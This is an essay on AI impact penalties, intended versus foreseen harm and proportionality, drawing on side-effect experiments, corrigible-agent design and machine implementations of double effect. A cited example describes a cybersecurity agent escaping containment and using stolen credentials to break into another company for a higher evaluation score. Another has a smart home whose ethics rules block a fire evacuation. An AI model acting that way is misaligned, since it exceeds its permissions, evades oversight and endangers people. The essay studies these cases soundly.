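Suppose that logging is worth 18 if it starts now and 16 if it starts next year. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30, and the authority will know which by next year.

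| Decision | If the forest is worth 0 | If the forest is worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Commit now to preserving it | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 16 | 30 | 23 |

If the authority had to decide today, it would log the forest. Waiting is better by 5, because the authority can then keep the forest unless it proves worthless. The benefit comes from what it learns during the year, since if it learned nothing, the best it could do afterwards would be to log for 16. The argument does not assume that the authority dislikes risk, since it only compares averages.

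The authority still has to know that the forest might be worth more than 20, in the same units as the timber, even if it doesn't know the actual value. If the forest might be worth either 0 or 20, waiting averages 18, no better than logging now. A penalty that only counts lost options doesn't use such a figure, so it would be the same for this forest as for one that could never be worth more than 5.

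### Irreversible harm in law

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. According to GDRC's online commentary *The Rio Declaration*, the declaration was the first global text to codify the precautionary approach. States still have to judge which damage is serious and which measures are cost-effective. In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the precautionary approach as a guide to the care that states must take to prevent significant environmental harm.

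According to Sunstein, US courts have required agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement while it can still affect the decision, before they make the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" that the statement must describe. The clause about these commitments used to cover "resources" (GovInfo), but since Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023, it has covered only "Federal resources" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). The extinction of a species on private land might now fall outside this clause, but the agency would still have to report it as an environmental effect if it was reasonably foreseeable.

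Irreversibility also matters when someone asks a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a project until the court decides the case. The claimant has to show that irreparable harm would otherwise follow. According to Sunstein, some federal appeals courts for years presumed such harm whenever an agency had failed to study a project's effects properly. They made an exception if the injunction would itself do irreparable damage to the environment. For example, stopping work on a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection could then spread through the forest.

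The US Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987, but added that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups tried to restrict naval training that could injure marine life. As Narodick (2015) explains, the Court required them to show that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm. Brooks (2023) argues that judges at this stage should openly consider option value, because they will be able to reconsider their decision later.

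Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave another reason for early injunctions in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Officials who approve a project without studying its effects become less willing to abandon it as the work advances, so a later study may come too late to change their minds. A reachability penalty would not capture this, because the formula assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for returning to the earlier state. If someone could still tear up a half-built road, the empty land counts as reachable, even if no one will do it.

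### Irreversible losses on every side

Sunstein objects that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time moves in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, nobody can use the oil during those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on its description. A government can remove a highway after a month, but it cannot go back and use the land differently during that month.

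He concludes that environmentalists must mean something narrower, a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Whether a change is large and whether it is for the worse are both value judgments.

Precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A country that burns less fossil fuel may build more nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks of their own, and it cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, had already argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, though he thought weaker versions such as Rio's were sensible. In the forest example, suppose the only timber buyer will leave if the authority waits. Logging next year is then worth 0, so waiting is worth 15 on average, and the authority should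 log now.

Sunstein still thought irreversibility mattered. He judged that the permanent losses from climate change justified permanent investments in reducing emissions, but he reached that view by comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. A rule against closing off options does not make that comparison.

He adds that people sometimes benefit from having fewer options. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and a constitution prevents later majorities from taking certain actions. A penalty on lost options would count both as damage.

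### The box test

The simplest reachability penalty is vulnerable to Sunstein's first objection. It uses the unreachability measure, which depends on how hard it would be to get from the present state back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

If the agent can never get back, the reachability $R$ is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum, regardless of how much has changed.

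Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure on a board where a box stands between the agent and a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move loses 1 point. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, and nothing can get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box right, where it can still move.

The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side. It can't restore the exact starting arrangement of agent and box on either route, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for both and the agent has no reason to take the longer one. On a scale where 1 is the safe route and 0 is the corner, agents with this penalty scored 0 under all three baselines, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1. A box in the corner makes every arrangement with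 the box elsewhere unreachable, so these measures penalize the corner more.

A measure that depends only on getting back to one exact state therefore fails because, as Sunstein points out, any act is irreversible if described precisely enough. Counting how many states an act makes unreachable avoids the problem on this board, because that number happens to match what a person would care about, which is whether the box is stuck.

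### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner hoped that if an agent stayed able to pursue arbitrary goals, it would also stay able to pursue the right one, much as leaving the forest standing keeps it available until the authority knows more. He told AXRP that this is because abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies, for example, can no longer achieve anything. He acknowledged that when he wrote his first paper on the method in 2019, he had no formal explanation of why it worked.

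Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli provided the best early evidence for the link in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, the Game of Life boards on which agents trained by Wainwright and Eckersley had destroyed new growth. These boards have billions of possible states, compared with dozens on the earlier gridworlds.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned from what the agent saw to compress each view of the board into a single number. The researchers used that number as the only auxiliary goal, without telling the network which patterns mattered. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

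| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell protected the green patterns better in two of the three tasks without spawners, but agents with this penalty earned less reward. Near spawners, where cells keep changing by themselves, these agents wandered and usually earned nothing.

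The results are good for a penalty that contained no information about green patterns. However, the auxiliary goal was not entirely random, because the network had learned from views of the game and its output reflected the patterns in them. Turner and colleagues also tried a truly random function of the view. It reduced side effects by 48% near spawners but made no difference when the agent had to remove red cells.

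If preserving arbitrary goals protects what people want, preserving more of them should protect it better. In the first task, the opposite happened:

| Auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four goals, the agent did more damage and earned less than with one. With eight, it did less damage but completed almost none of its task. The researchers were surprised by this result and did not explain it. The side-effect score weighted every green pattern equally, so the experiment did not test whether the penalty protects what matters most.

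By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using such penalties to contain very powerful systems. He said on the AXRP podcast that even if designers could reliably set how much impact to allow, competing firms would keep raising the limit.

### A scratched wall and a lost species

Outside a game, the things an agent can destroy differ greatly in importance. Suppose a building project could permanently scratch a wall or wipe out a species. The wall is either clean or scratched and the species is either alive or extinct, which gives four states. Either action makes two of them unreachable, the clean-wall states in the first case and the living-species states in the second, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for each.

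A more detailed description can make the result worse, as with the colours of the vase. If the wall has ten panels that can each be scratched, scratching all ten makes more than 99.9% of the states unreachable. Extinction still makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty for the scratches is about twice the penalty for extinction.

Weighting the states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested, only partly solves this. In the four-state example, if the designer gives each state with a living species 99 times the weight of each state without one, the penalty for extinction rises to 0.99, but the penalty for the scratch stays at 0.5, because half of the states with a living species have a clean wall. As long as the weights do not depend on the wall's condition, extinction can never count for more than twice as much as the scratch, so weighting states is a poor way to express that people barely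 care about the wall.

The designer could instead leave the scratch out of the description, so that a clean wall and a scratched one count as the same state. Another solution is to replace the states with goals. If keeping the species alive has a weight of 100 and keeping the wall clean has a weight of 1, an attainable-utility penalty is 100 times as large for extinction as for the scratch. Both solutions work only because someone has decided that the species matters more than the wall.

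Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility that is even harder to capture by counting. People who mourn a species often mean that it was unique and irreplaceable, not just expensive to restore. He accepts that they still make trade-offs and will pay only a limited amount to save it. That limit can be expressed as a weight, which people have to supply.

AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the penalty measures the robot's abilities rather than the person's, when a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer display it. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's, and that he did not know how to solve the problems of measuring what people can do. He also expected impact measures to have trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on what people want. An agent that can save only one of two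 buildings from a fire cannot choose between them by following a rule to keep every option open.

### Ranking impact above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility as part of a larger design. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in strict order of priority: to wait for human approval, to keep its off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid impact, and to do its task.

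The fourth objective adapts attainable utility to an agent that cannot see the whole world. Let $b$ be the agent's present belief about the state of the world, and $b'$ its belief after an action and any human reply. With $k$ auxiliary goals $u^{(i)}$, each scored from 0 to 1, the impact is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

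The weight on this term is so large that no task reward can make up for an impact. For example, if the task's value ranges from −10 to 10 and the smallest impact the agent must avoid is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. Under the ordinary penalty, a valuable omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, but Nayebi's ranking puts preserving the eggs above making the omelette if one of the auxiliary goals needs them whole.

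The choice of auxiliary goals therefore matters a great deal, but Nayebi's proofs do not depend on any particular choice. Nayebi's examples are whether people can still shut the agent down and whether its power supply survives. If those were the only two goals, the measure would assign no impact to wiping out a species. As another safeguard, the agent waits for approval, and a person could refuse to let it proceed. That person would then be making the value judgment that the impact term leaves out.

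The guarantees also depend on measuring each objective accurately. Nayebi reports that current methods for measuring truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that agents working for several hours will need richer training data.

### When looking closes off an option

Arrow and Fisher recommend waiting because the authority can learn while losing only time. Sometimes, learning itself removes an option. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and a read receipt shows the sender that someone has seen the message. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models detect this.

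Each model played 60 short stories in which it could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it had read stayed true. In one story, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van, and there is a 70% chance that someone forgot it. The model can go back and load the head itself. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, and the model can no longer load it. Looking at the photo lowers the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%.

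In half of the stories, the best policy was to leave one such record unread. It would have succeeded 91% of the time.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

The Claude models and GPT-6 Luna apparently understood the rule, since after reading a harmful record they either gave up the change it had blocked or, when they attempted it, mostly noted that it would fail. But they did not apply the rule before reading. A one-sentence warning in the instructions that reading a record can make some changes impossible prevented a third to a half of their harmful reads. Repeating the warning under every record cut their rate of harmful reads to 1–6%. Neither version helped GPT-4o-mini. The stories are artificial, and the danger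 of reading is explicit in their rule, as it rarely is in real tasks. An agent doing real work might therefore miss such effects more often.

A penalty on lost options can discourage actions that a task requires. Zhang included 15 stories in which the model should read a record even though doing so blocks a change. In one, reading a list fixes the category in which a lantern is registered. The model does not need to change it, but has to know the category to send a friend to the right tent. In these stories, a policy of never reading anything keeps every change available but succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 90% for the best policy. The best policy gives up options that the task does not need, and an agent can identify those only if it knows what the task is for.

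## Intended harm and foreseen side effects

A penalty on lost options is the same whether an agent destroys something on purpose or as a foreseen side effect, but the doctrine of double effect treats the two cases very differently.

### From self-defence to the two bombers

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the *Summa Theologiae* whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense. Augustine had held that a private person may not. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But the man may use no more force than he needs, and he may not intend to kill. Aquinas allowed only people with public authority, such as soldiers, to intend to kill, and they must do so for the public good.

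Catholic writers later turned this answer into the doctrine's four conditions, which concern the act itself, the intention, the means and the proportion of good to harm. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that a person who could achieve the good without the harm should do so. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that the person must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm.

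In traditional Catholic teaching, no benefit can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Secular versions of double effect tend to hold only that a reason good enough to justify causing harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify causing the same harm as a means.

*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) gives the standard illustration, in which two pilots fighting in a just war each bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Both buildings are destroyed and the war is won. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die because their deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrendering, and he bombs the facility only to make the explosion large enough to kill them. The doctrine of double effect permits the tactical bomber's raid if the military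 gain is large enough, but forbids the terror bomber's. An impact penalty would be the same for both, since the pilots make the same movements and cause the same destruction.

### Whether an intention can make an act wrong

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine by changing which harmful acts it treats as harder to justify. He singled out what he called direct agency, in which a person deliberately involves others in something to further his purpose, and harm comes to them at least partly from that involvement. The terror bomber involves the children in this way, but the tactical bomber does not, because his raid would have worked just as well if the hospital had been empty. Quinn thought direct agency was not always wrong but needed a larger benefit to justify it, because the person not only harms the victims but also presumes that they are available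 for his purposes.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that the doctrine of double effect wrongly makes permission depend on the agent's intentions. If a pilot asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs, she wrote, it would be very odd to tell him to look inward and find out what he would be intending. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as who will die and what the raid will achieve. She made the same point about a doctor who hates her dying patient. If the only drug that will relieve his pain will also kill him, and he wants it, the doctor may give it to him even if she relishes his death, so he does not have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

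In *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon tried to explain why intention seems to matter even though he thinks it usually doesn't decide such cases. A hospital may let one patient die if the medicine he needs would cure five others, but it may not withhold the medicine so that he dies and his organs can save five people who need transplants. Scanlon's explanation is that a shortage of medicine justifies an exception to the duty to treat a patient, while a shortage of organs does not. The more obvious explanation is that the hospital intends the patient's death only in the second case. People confuse the two explanations because they use the same principle to decide what to do and, afterwards, to judge how someone reasoned, and intention matters to that later judgment.

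McMahan replied that nobody has to introspect to decide what is permissible. A person who wants to act rightly usually settles that before forming an intention. The terror bomber already has an intention, so he can ask whether he may bomb for that reason, and the answer is no. McMahan also pointed out that many of these critics think killing is worse than letting die, which likewise depends on facts about the agent. He imagines a man whom a murderer is about to shoot. You may stand by, because saving him would break several of your bones, but you may not shoot him first to keep his organs usable for transplants, even though he would die at the same time anyway. If the agent's role can matter when the victim fares no worse, the agent's intention might matter too, though the argument doesn't show that it does. McMahan thought double effect had probably become a minority position among moral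 philosophers.

A designer has a reason to care about the difference between intended and foreseen harm even if Thomson is right. Suppose the hospital moves its patients out the night before the raid. The tactical bomber flies as planned, but the terror bomber looks for another hospital. An agent that uses harm as a means will look for another way to cause that harm if its first attempt is blocked, so knowing its intention helps to predict what it will do next.

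### Whether the terror bomber needs anyone to die

Applying the doctrine also requires identifying what a person intends, which has proved difficult. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that people are dead. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. The bomber could therefore claim that he intended them to seem dead and merely foresaw that they would actually die. McMahan (1994) wrote in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that on so narrow a view of what people intend, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

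Philippa Foot made the same point with a case in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with his head outside. Water is rising behind him, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, presumably because being blown to pieces is so close to dying. But she saw that they would struggle to say how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

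Quinn hoped to avoid the problem by arguing that it does not matter whether the bomber intends deaths or the appearance of deaths, because either way the bomber deliberately involves people in an explosion that kills them. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) offers a counterexample. Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse by lying about the music there. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition puts Jack in the same class as the terror bomber.

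Quinn could exclude Jack by requiring that the harm come from the very thing that served the agent's purpose, but this would also excuse the terror bomber. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, which is not what killed Sam, and the bomber needed people to seem dead, which is not what killed them. Quinn could exclude Jack more simply by counting only harm that the agent foresees, but this would depart from his own definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have made many proposals about the problem of closeness without clearly resolving it.

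### Two meanings of "side effect"

In AI research, a side effect is a change that the task did not need. In the doctrine of double effect, it is a harm that the agent did not intend, even if the agent could not have avoided it. Accidents like the broken vase fit both definitions, but some other cases fit only one.

Suppose an agent looks after the plumbing in a block of flats. In four separate cases, it can complete a task by flooding a tenant's flat, which ruins her furniture. Each task earns 50 points, each flood incurs a penalty of 10, and doing nothing scores 0.

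- **Avoidable and unintended.** The agent drains a boiler through a leaking pipe. A sound pipe would have reduced its reward by 1 point.
- **Unavoidable and unintended.** The agent replaces the block's corroded water main, and every way of doing so lets water into the flat.
- **A means.** The agent can't replace the main while the tenant is at home, and she refuses to leave. It floods the flat so that the damage will drive her out, and nothing else would work.
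- **The goal.** The landlord has quarrelled with the tenant and orders the agent to ruin her furniture.

| Case | Side effect in AI research? | Side effect in the doctrine? | Agent with an impact penalty | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable, unintended | Yes | Yes | Uses the sound pipe (49 against 40) | Forbids the flood |
| Unavoidable, unintended | No | Yes | Floods the flat (40 against 0) | Permits it if the main matters enough |
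| A means | No | No | Floods the flat (40 against 0) | Forbids it |
| The goal | No | No | Floods the flat (40 against 0) | Forbids it |

The penalty and the doctrine give the same result for the leaking pipe but different results for driving the tenant out. Adjusting the penalty cannot make them match in both cases. The reward and the deviation are the same whether the water gets in by accident or is used to drive the tenant out, so any value of $\beta$ that permits one flood permits the other. If the designer makes the penalty more than five times as large, the agent leaves the flat dry in both cases and the block never gets its new main.

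Impact penalties were never meant to correct a malicious order, so the case of the quarrelling landlord is a weak objection to them. The case of driving out the tenant is a stronger one, because nobody told the agent to flood anything. The penalty would help if the agent had an alternative that reduced its reward only slightly. If it could persuade the tenant to leave by paying for a hotel, and this reduced its reward by 5 points, it would score 45 without flooding the flat. Because the flood would then be unnecessary, it would count as a side effect in the AI sense, even though the agent would be using it as a means.

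### Programs that test for a means

A designer could try to add the missing distinction to an agent, but few have. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed three that had applied double effect in a computational framework.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. An action satisfies the doctrine if it is not forbidden, if its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount, if the agent intends a good effect and no bad one, and if no bad effect is a means to a good one. The paper also proposes a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but the program omits it because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

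Their test for a means removes the things involved in the harm and checks whether the agent still gets what it wants. Let $\Gamma$ be everything the program knows about the situation, $f$ a bad effect and $g$ a later good one. Let $\Gamma_{-f}$ be what remains after deleting every statement that mentions a person or object involved in $f$. Then $f$ is a means to $g$ if

$$\Gamma \vdash f \text{ and } g, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Gamma_{-f} \vdash \text{not } g$$

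where $\vdash$ means that the program can derive what follows from what comes before.

They tried the test on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. If the program deletes that person, the trolley still takes the side track and the two survive, so the death is a side effect and the action passes. In the second version, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means and the action fails.

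The authors call the definition "far from perfect". It gives odd results when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. Amputating a patient's leg to save their life seems to be such a case. If the program deletes the patient, nobody's life is saved, so the test would probably treat the amputation as a forbidden means.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses causal models instead. (This Lindner is not the one who wrote about chemical plants.) A person describes the situation as a set of true-or-false variables, with an equation for what causes each consequence. To test whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program sets the harm itself to false, rather than removing the person harmed. It leaves the chosen action in place and checks whether the good effect disappears.

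HERA's version of double effect can give surprising results. In one example, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA permits this because its model makes the boat's survival depend on throwing him out, so the other three would be safe even if he lived. In another, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. HERA forbids the lie even though his health is worth 5, because the false belief has a value of −1 and he would not have exercised without it.

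Neither program solves the problem of closeness. HERA's verdict on the terror bomber would depend on how someone wrote the equations. If the equations make people seem dead because they are dead, the deaths are a means. If the equations make people seem dead because of the bombing, the program can set the deaths to false without changing the enemy's surrender, so the deaths are a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test would count the deaths as a means either way, since without the people nobody could seem dead. But in the cave case, it would probably count the fat man's death as a side effect, since deleting him clears the exit and the other explorers escape.

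### What someone has to supply

In both systems, a person has to specify which effects are bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a function giving the value of every effect already exists, and in their simulations they set each death at −1. They also supplied the agent's obligation to save the two people on the track, and the program derived the agent's intentions from that obligation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel entered both values and intentions by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a person must build HERA's causal models in advance and that HERA cannot revise them when circumstances change.

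A small mistake in these values can have serious results. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that ran a reimplementation of HERA. When there was a fire at night, the designers expected the system to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. They had given people's safety a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, and the program ruled out the evacuation.

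An impact penalty would have handled this better, because a 1-point penalty would not have stopped an agent from gaining 10 points. The designers could not agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer on the causal path to safety. This changes the verdict even though the house, the fire and everyone's preferences stay the same.

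It is also hard to state the intentions of a system that nobody programmed in logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both choose the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs. Both systems can have the same options and values, so an observer who knew only these could not tell which one violates the doctrine. If the system is a black box, its designers can ask it what it intends, but they have to trust the answer.

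The distinction between intended harm and foreseen side effects is also hard to apply to the kind of agent for which researchers developed impact penalties. The agent's only aim is to maximize reward, and in the basic model a state is a single unit with no good or bad parts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest dividing states into separate variables, giving each a value, and naming particular states as goals. But a designer who did all that would have written much of the list that the penalty was supposed to replace.

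### What people call intentional

A designer might instead train a program on people's judgments about which effects are intentional. An experiment in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) suggests that these judgments already include moral judgments. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the harm follows. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

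Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to capture a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of it, 30% said he had done that intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in the two experiments gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

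Many later studies have found the same pattern, but researchers disagree about the cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. Adams and Steadman offered an explanation of the second kind, that people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman. In his reply, Knobe noted that they did not dispute his finding about how people use the word.

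Defenders of double effect can answer, following Scanlon, that doing something intentionally can mean either just being aware of doing it or treating it as a reason to act. The doctrine uses the second, narrower sense, and the chairman never treated the harm as a reason. This reply protects the doctrine's definition, but it does not explain the experiment's results, because the chairman was just as aware of the side effect in the version where he helped the environment.

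The same bias may affect the doctrine's own examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who saves a rare wildflower by diverting a trolley onto a workman. A reader may be inclined to say that this person intends the workman's death, while someone who diverts the same trolley to save five people only foresees it. But the workman's death does nothing to help save either the flower or the five people. If people call a harm intended because they have already judged the act wrong, the distinction cannot explain why the act is wrong. A program trained on their answers would learn their moral views along with the difference between a means and a side effect.

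### Whose intention counts

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts should look for intention only in people, such as those who choose an AI system's objective or training data, deploy it, write its prompts or monitor it afterwards. He says the system has a goal, but he defines intention as a person's act of choosing and endorsing that goal. Courts would divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

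This works well for the quarrelling landlord, who ordered the damage, but less well when a system finds a harmful means by itself. In one of Hilbert's own examples, developers had disabled a cybersecurity agent's safety classifiers to measure what it could do. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unconnected company so that it would score higher on the evaluation. A court could reasonably hold the developers responsible for running the test that way. But they intended only to measure the agent's abilities, so a rule based only on human intentions would treat the break-in as a side effect of the test.

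The formal tests could classify the break-in differently without settling whether the agent has a mind. If the agent had to enter the company's systems to raise its score by that route, the break-in was a means. To forbid it for that reason, a designer would still have to specify in advance that entering another company's systems without permission is a bad effect.

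## The proportionality condition: how much good excuses a side effect

A harm needs a justification even if nobody intends it. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may intend only to relieve the pain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this intention does not excuse the death. Under the last of double effect's four conditions, a person may cause an unintended harm only for a proportionate reason. Writers have understood "proportionate" in three ways, and each requires a person to know a different amount about the value of things.

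### No more harm than necessary, a grave reason, or a greater good

Kaczor (1998) traces how the meaning of proportionality changed in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*. Aquinas compared the means with the end. A man defending himself may use only the force he needs, so if a push would stop the attacker, he may not use a knife. Aquinas did not weigh one life against another. On Kaczor's interpretation, a man may risk killing five attackers, or five hundred, to save only himself.

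Jean Pierre Gury, a French Jesuit whose 19th-century textbook popularized the modern conditions, required a proportionately grave reason for causing a harmful side effect. A reason was grave enough if no virtue, such as justice or charity, obliged the person to refrain. People had to spare their neighbours harm if they could do so without a proportionately serious loss to themselves, but they did not always have to choose what was best overall. Later textbooks simply compared the effects. For example, Gerald Kelly wrote in 1949 that the good effect must be important enough to "balance or outweigh" the harmful one.

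Of these readings, only Aquinas's can be applied without ranking different goods, and it doesn't always work. Suppose an agent has to replace the water main under a block of flats. Three routes would serve equally well, but each would flood some flats and kill some trees.

| Route | Flats flooded | Trees killed |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 2 |
| East | 3 | 5 |
| South | 1 | 6 |

The agent can reject the east route without knowing how a flat compares with a tree, because the north route floods no more flats and kills fewer trees. It can't choose between north and south that way, because the south route floods two fewer flats but kills four more trees. South does less harm only if flooding a flat is worse than killing two trees. To decide whether the new main justifies any of this damage, as Kelly and Gury would require, the agent also needs to know how much the main matters and, under Gury's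 test, what it owes the tenants.

The more kinds of harm there are, the less likely it is that one option is better on all of them. If two options differ at random and independently on $n$ kinds of harm, the chance that one of them is better on all $n$ is $2^{1-n}$, which is a half for two kinds and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is usually higher in practice, because real harms often rise and fall together. Careful digging, for example, spares both flats and trees. Someone still has to list the harms and decide which changes are bad. If the trees are diseased and the tenants want them removed, the east route is better than the north one.

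### The dispute among Catholic theologians

Proportionalism is the movement that put this condition at the centre of Catholic ethics. Cavanaugh (1995) traces it to an article that the German theologian Peter Knauer first published in French in 1965. Knauer called double effect "the fundamental principle of all morality". He argued that every choice gives up some other value, so every act has a bad effect that needs justification.

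Knauer also changed what it means to intend a harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life removes it deliberately, but Knauer held that the surgeon does not intend the loss in the moral sense, because the surgeon has a good enough reason for it. If a good enough reason determines what a person intends, the conditions about intention and means add nothing, and proportionality is the only condition left.

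Knauer thought an act lacked a proportionate reason if it defeated its own purpose in the long run, like a student who works so hard without rest that she learns less. He did not want people to add up goods, and this test seems to involve only one value at a time. Kaczor objects that Knauer's examples still compare good and bad effects. Knauer wrote, for example, that people may tolerate deaths in traffic accidents because abolishing traffic would cause more deaths, such as from starvation. That comparison is easy because both sides count deaths, but most proportionalists also compared different kinds of good.

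The American theologian Richard McCormick argued that when harms conflict, people should choose the lesser evil, since the only alternative is to choose the greater one, which is absurd. His opponent Germain Grisez, who quotes the argument in *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), replied that it assumes people can tell which evil is lesser.

Bernard Hoose, a British proportionalist, made a stronger case with an example. Enemy soldiers come to your house looking for a wounded friend hiding there. Traditional teaching forbids you to lie to them, but if you tell the truth and they attack him, the same teaching allows you to kill them all when nothing less will save him. Hoose pointed out that a small untruth might have prevented the bloodshed.

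John Paul II (1993), in *Veritatis Splendor*, a papal letter on moral teaching, rejected proportionalism. He agreed that responsible people consider consequences, but argued that the morality of an act depends first on what the person chooses to do, and that some choices, such as torture or slavery, are wrong whatever good they might achieve. He also argued, without relying on theology, that nobody can calculate all the effects of an act and that the criteria for measuring them "remain obscure", so such a calculation cannot justify an absolute obligation.

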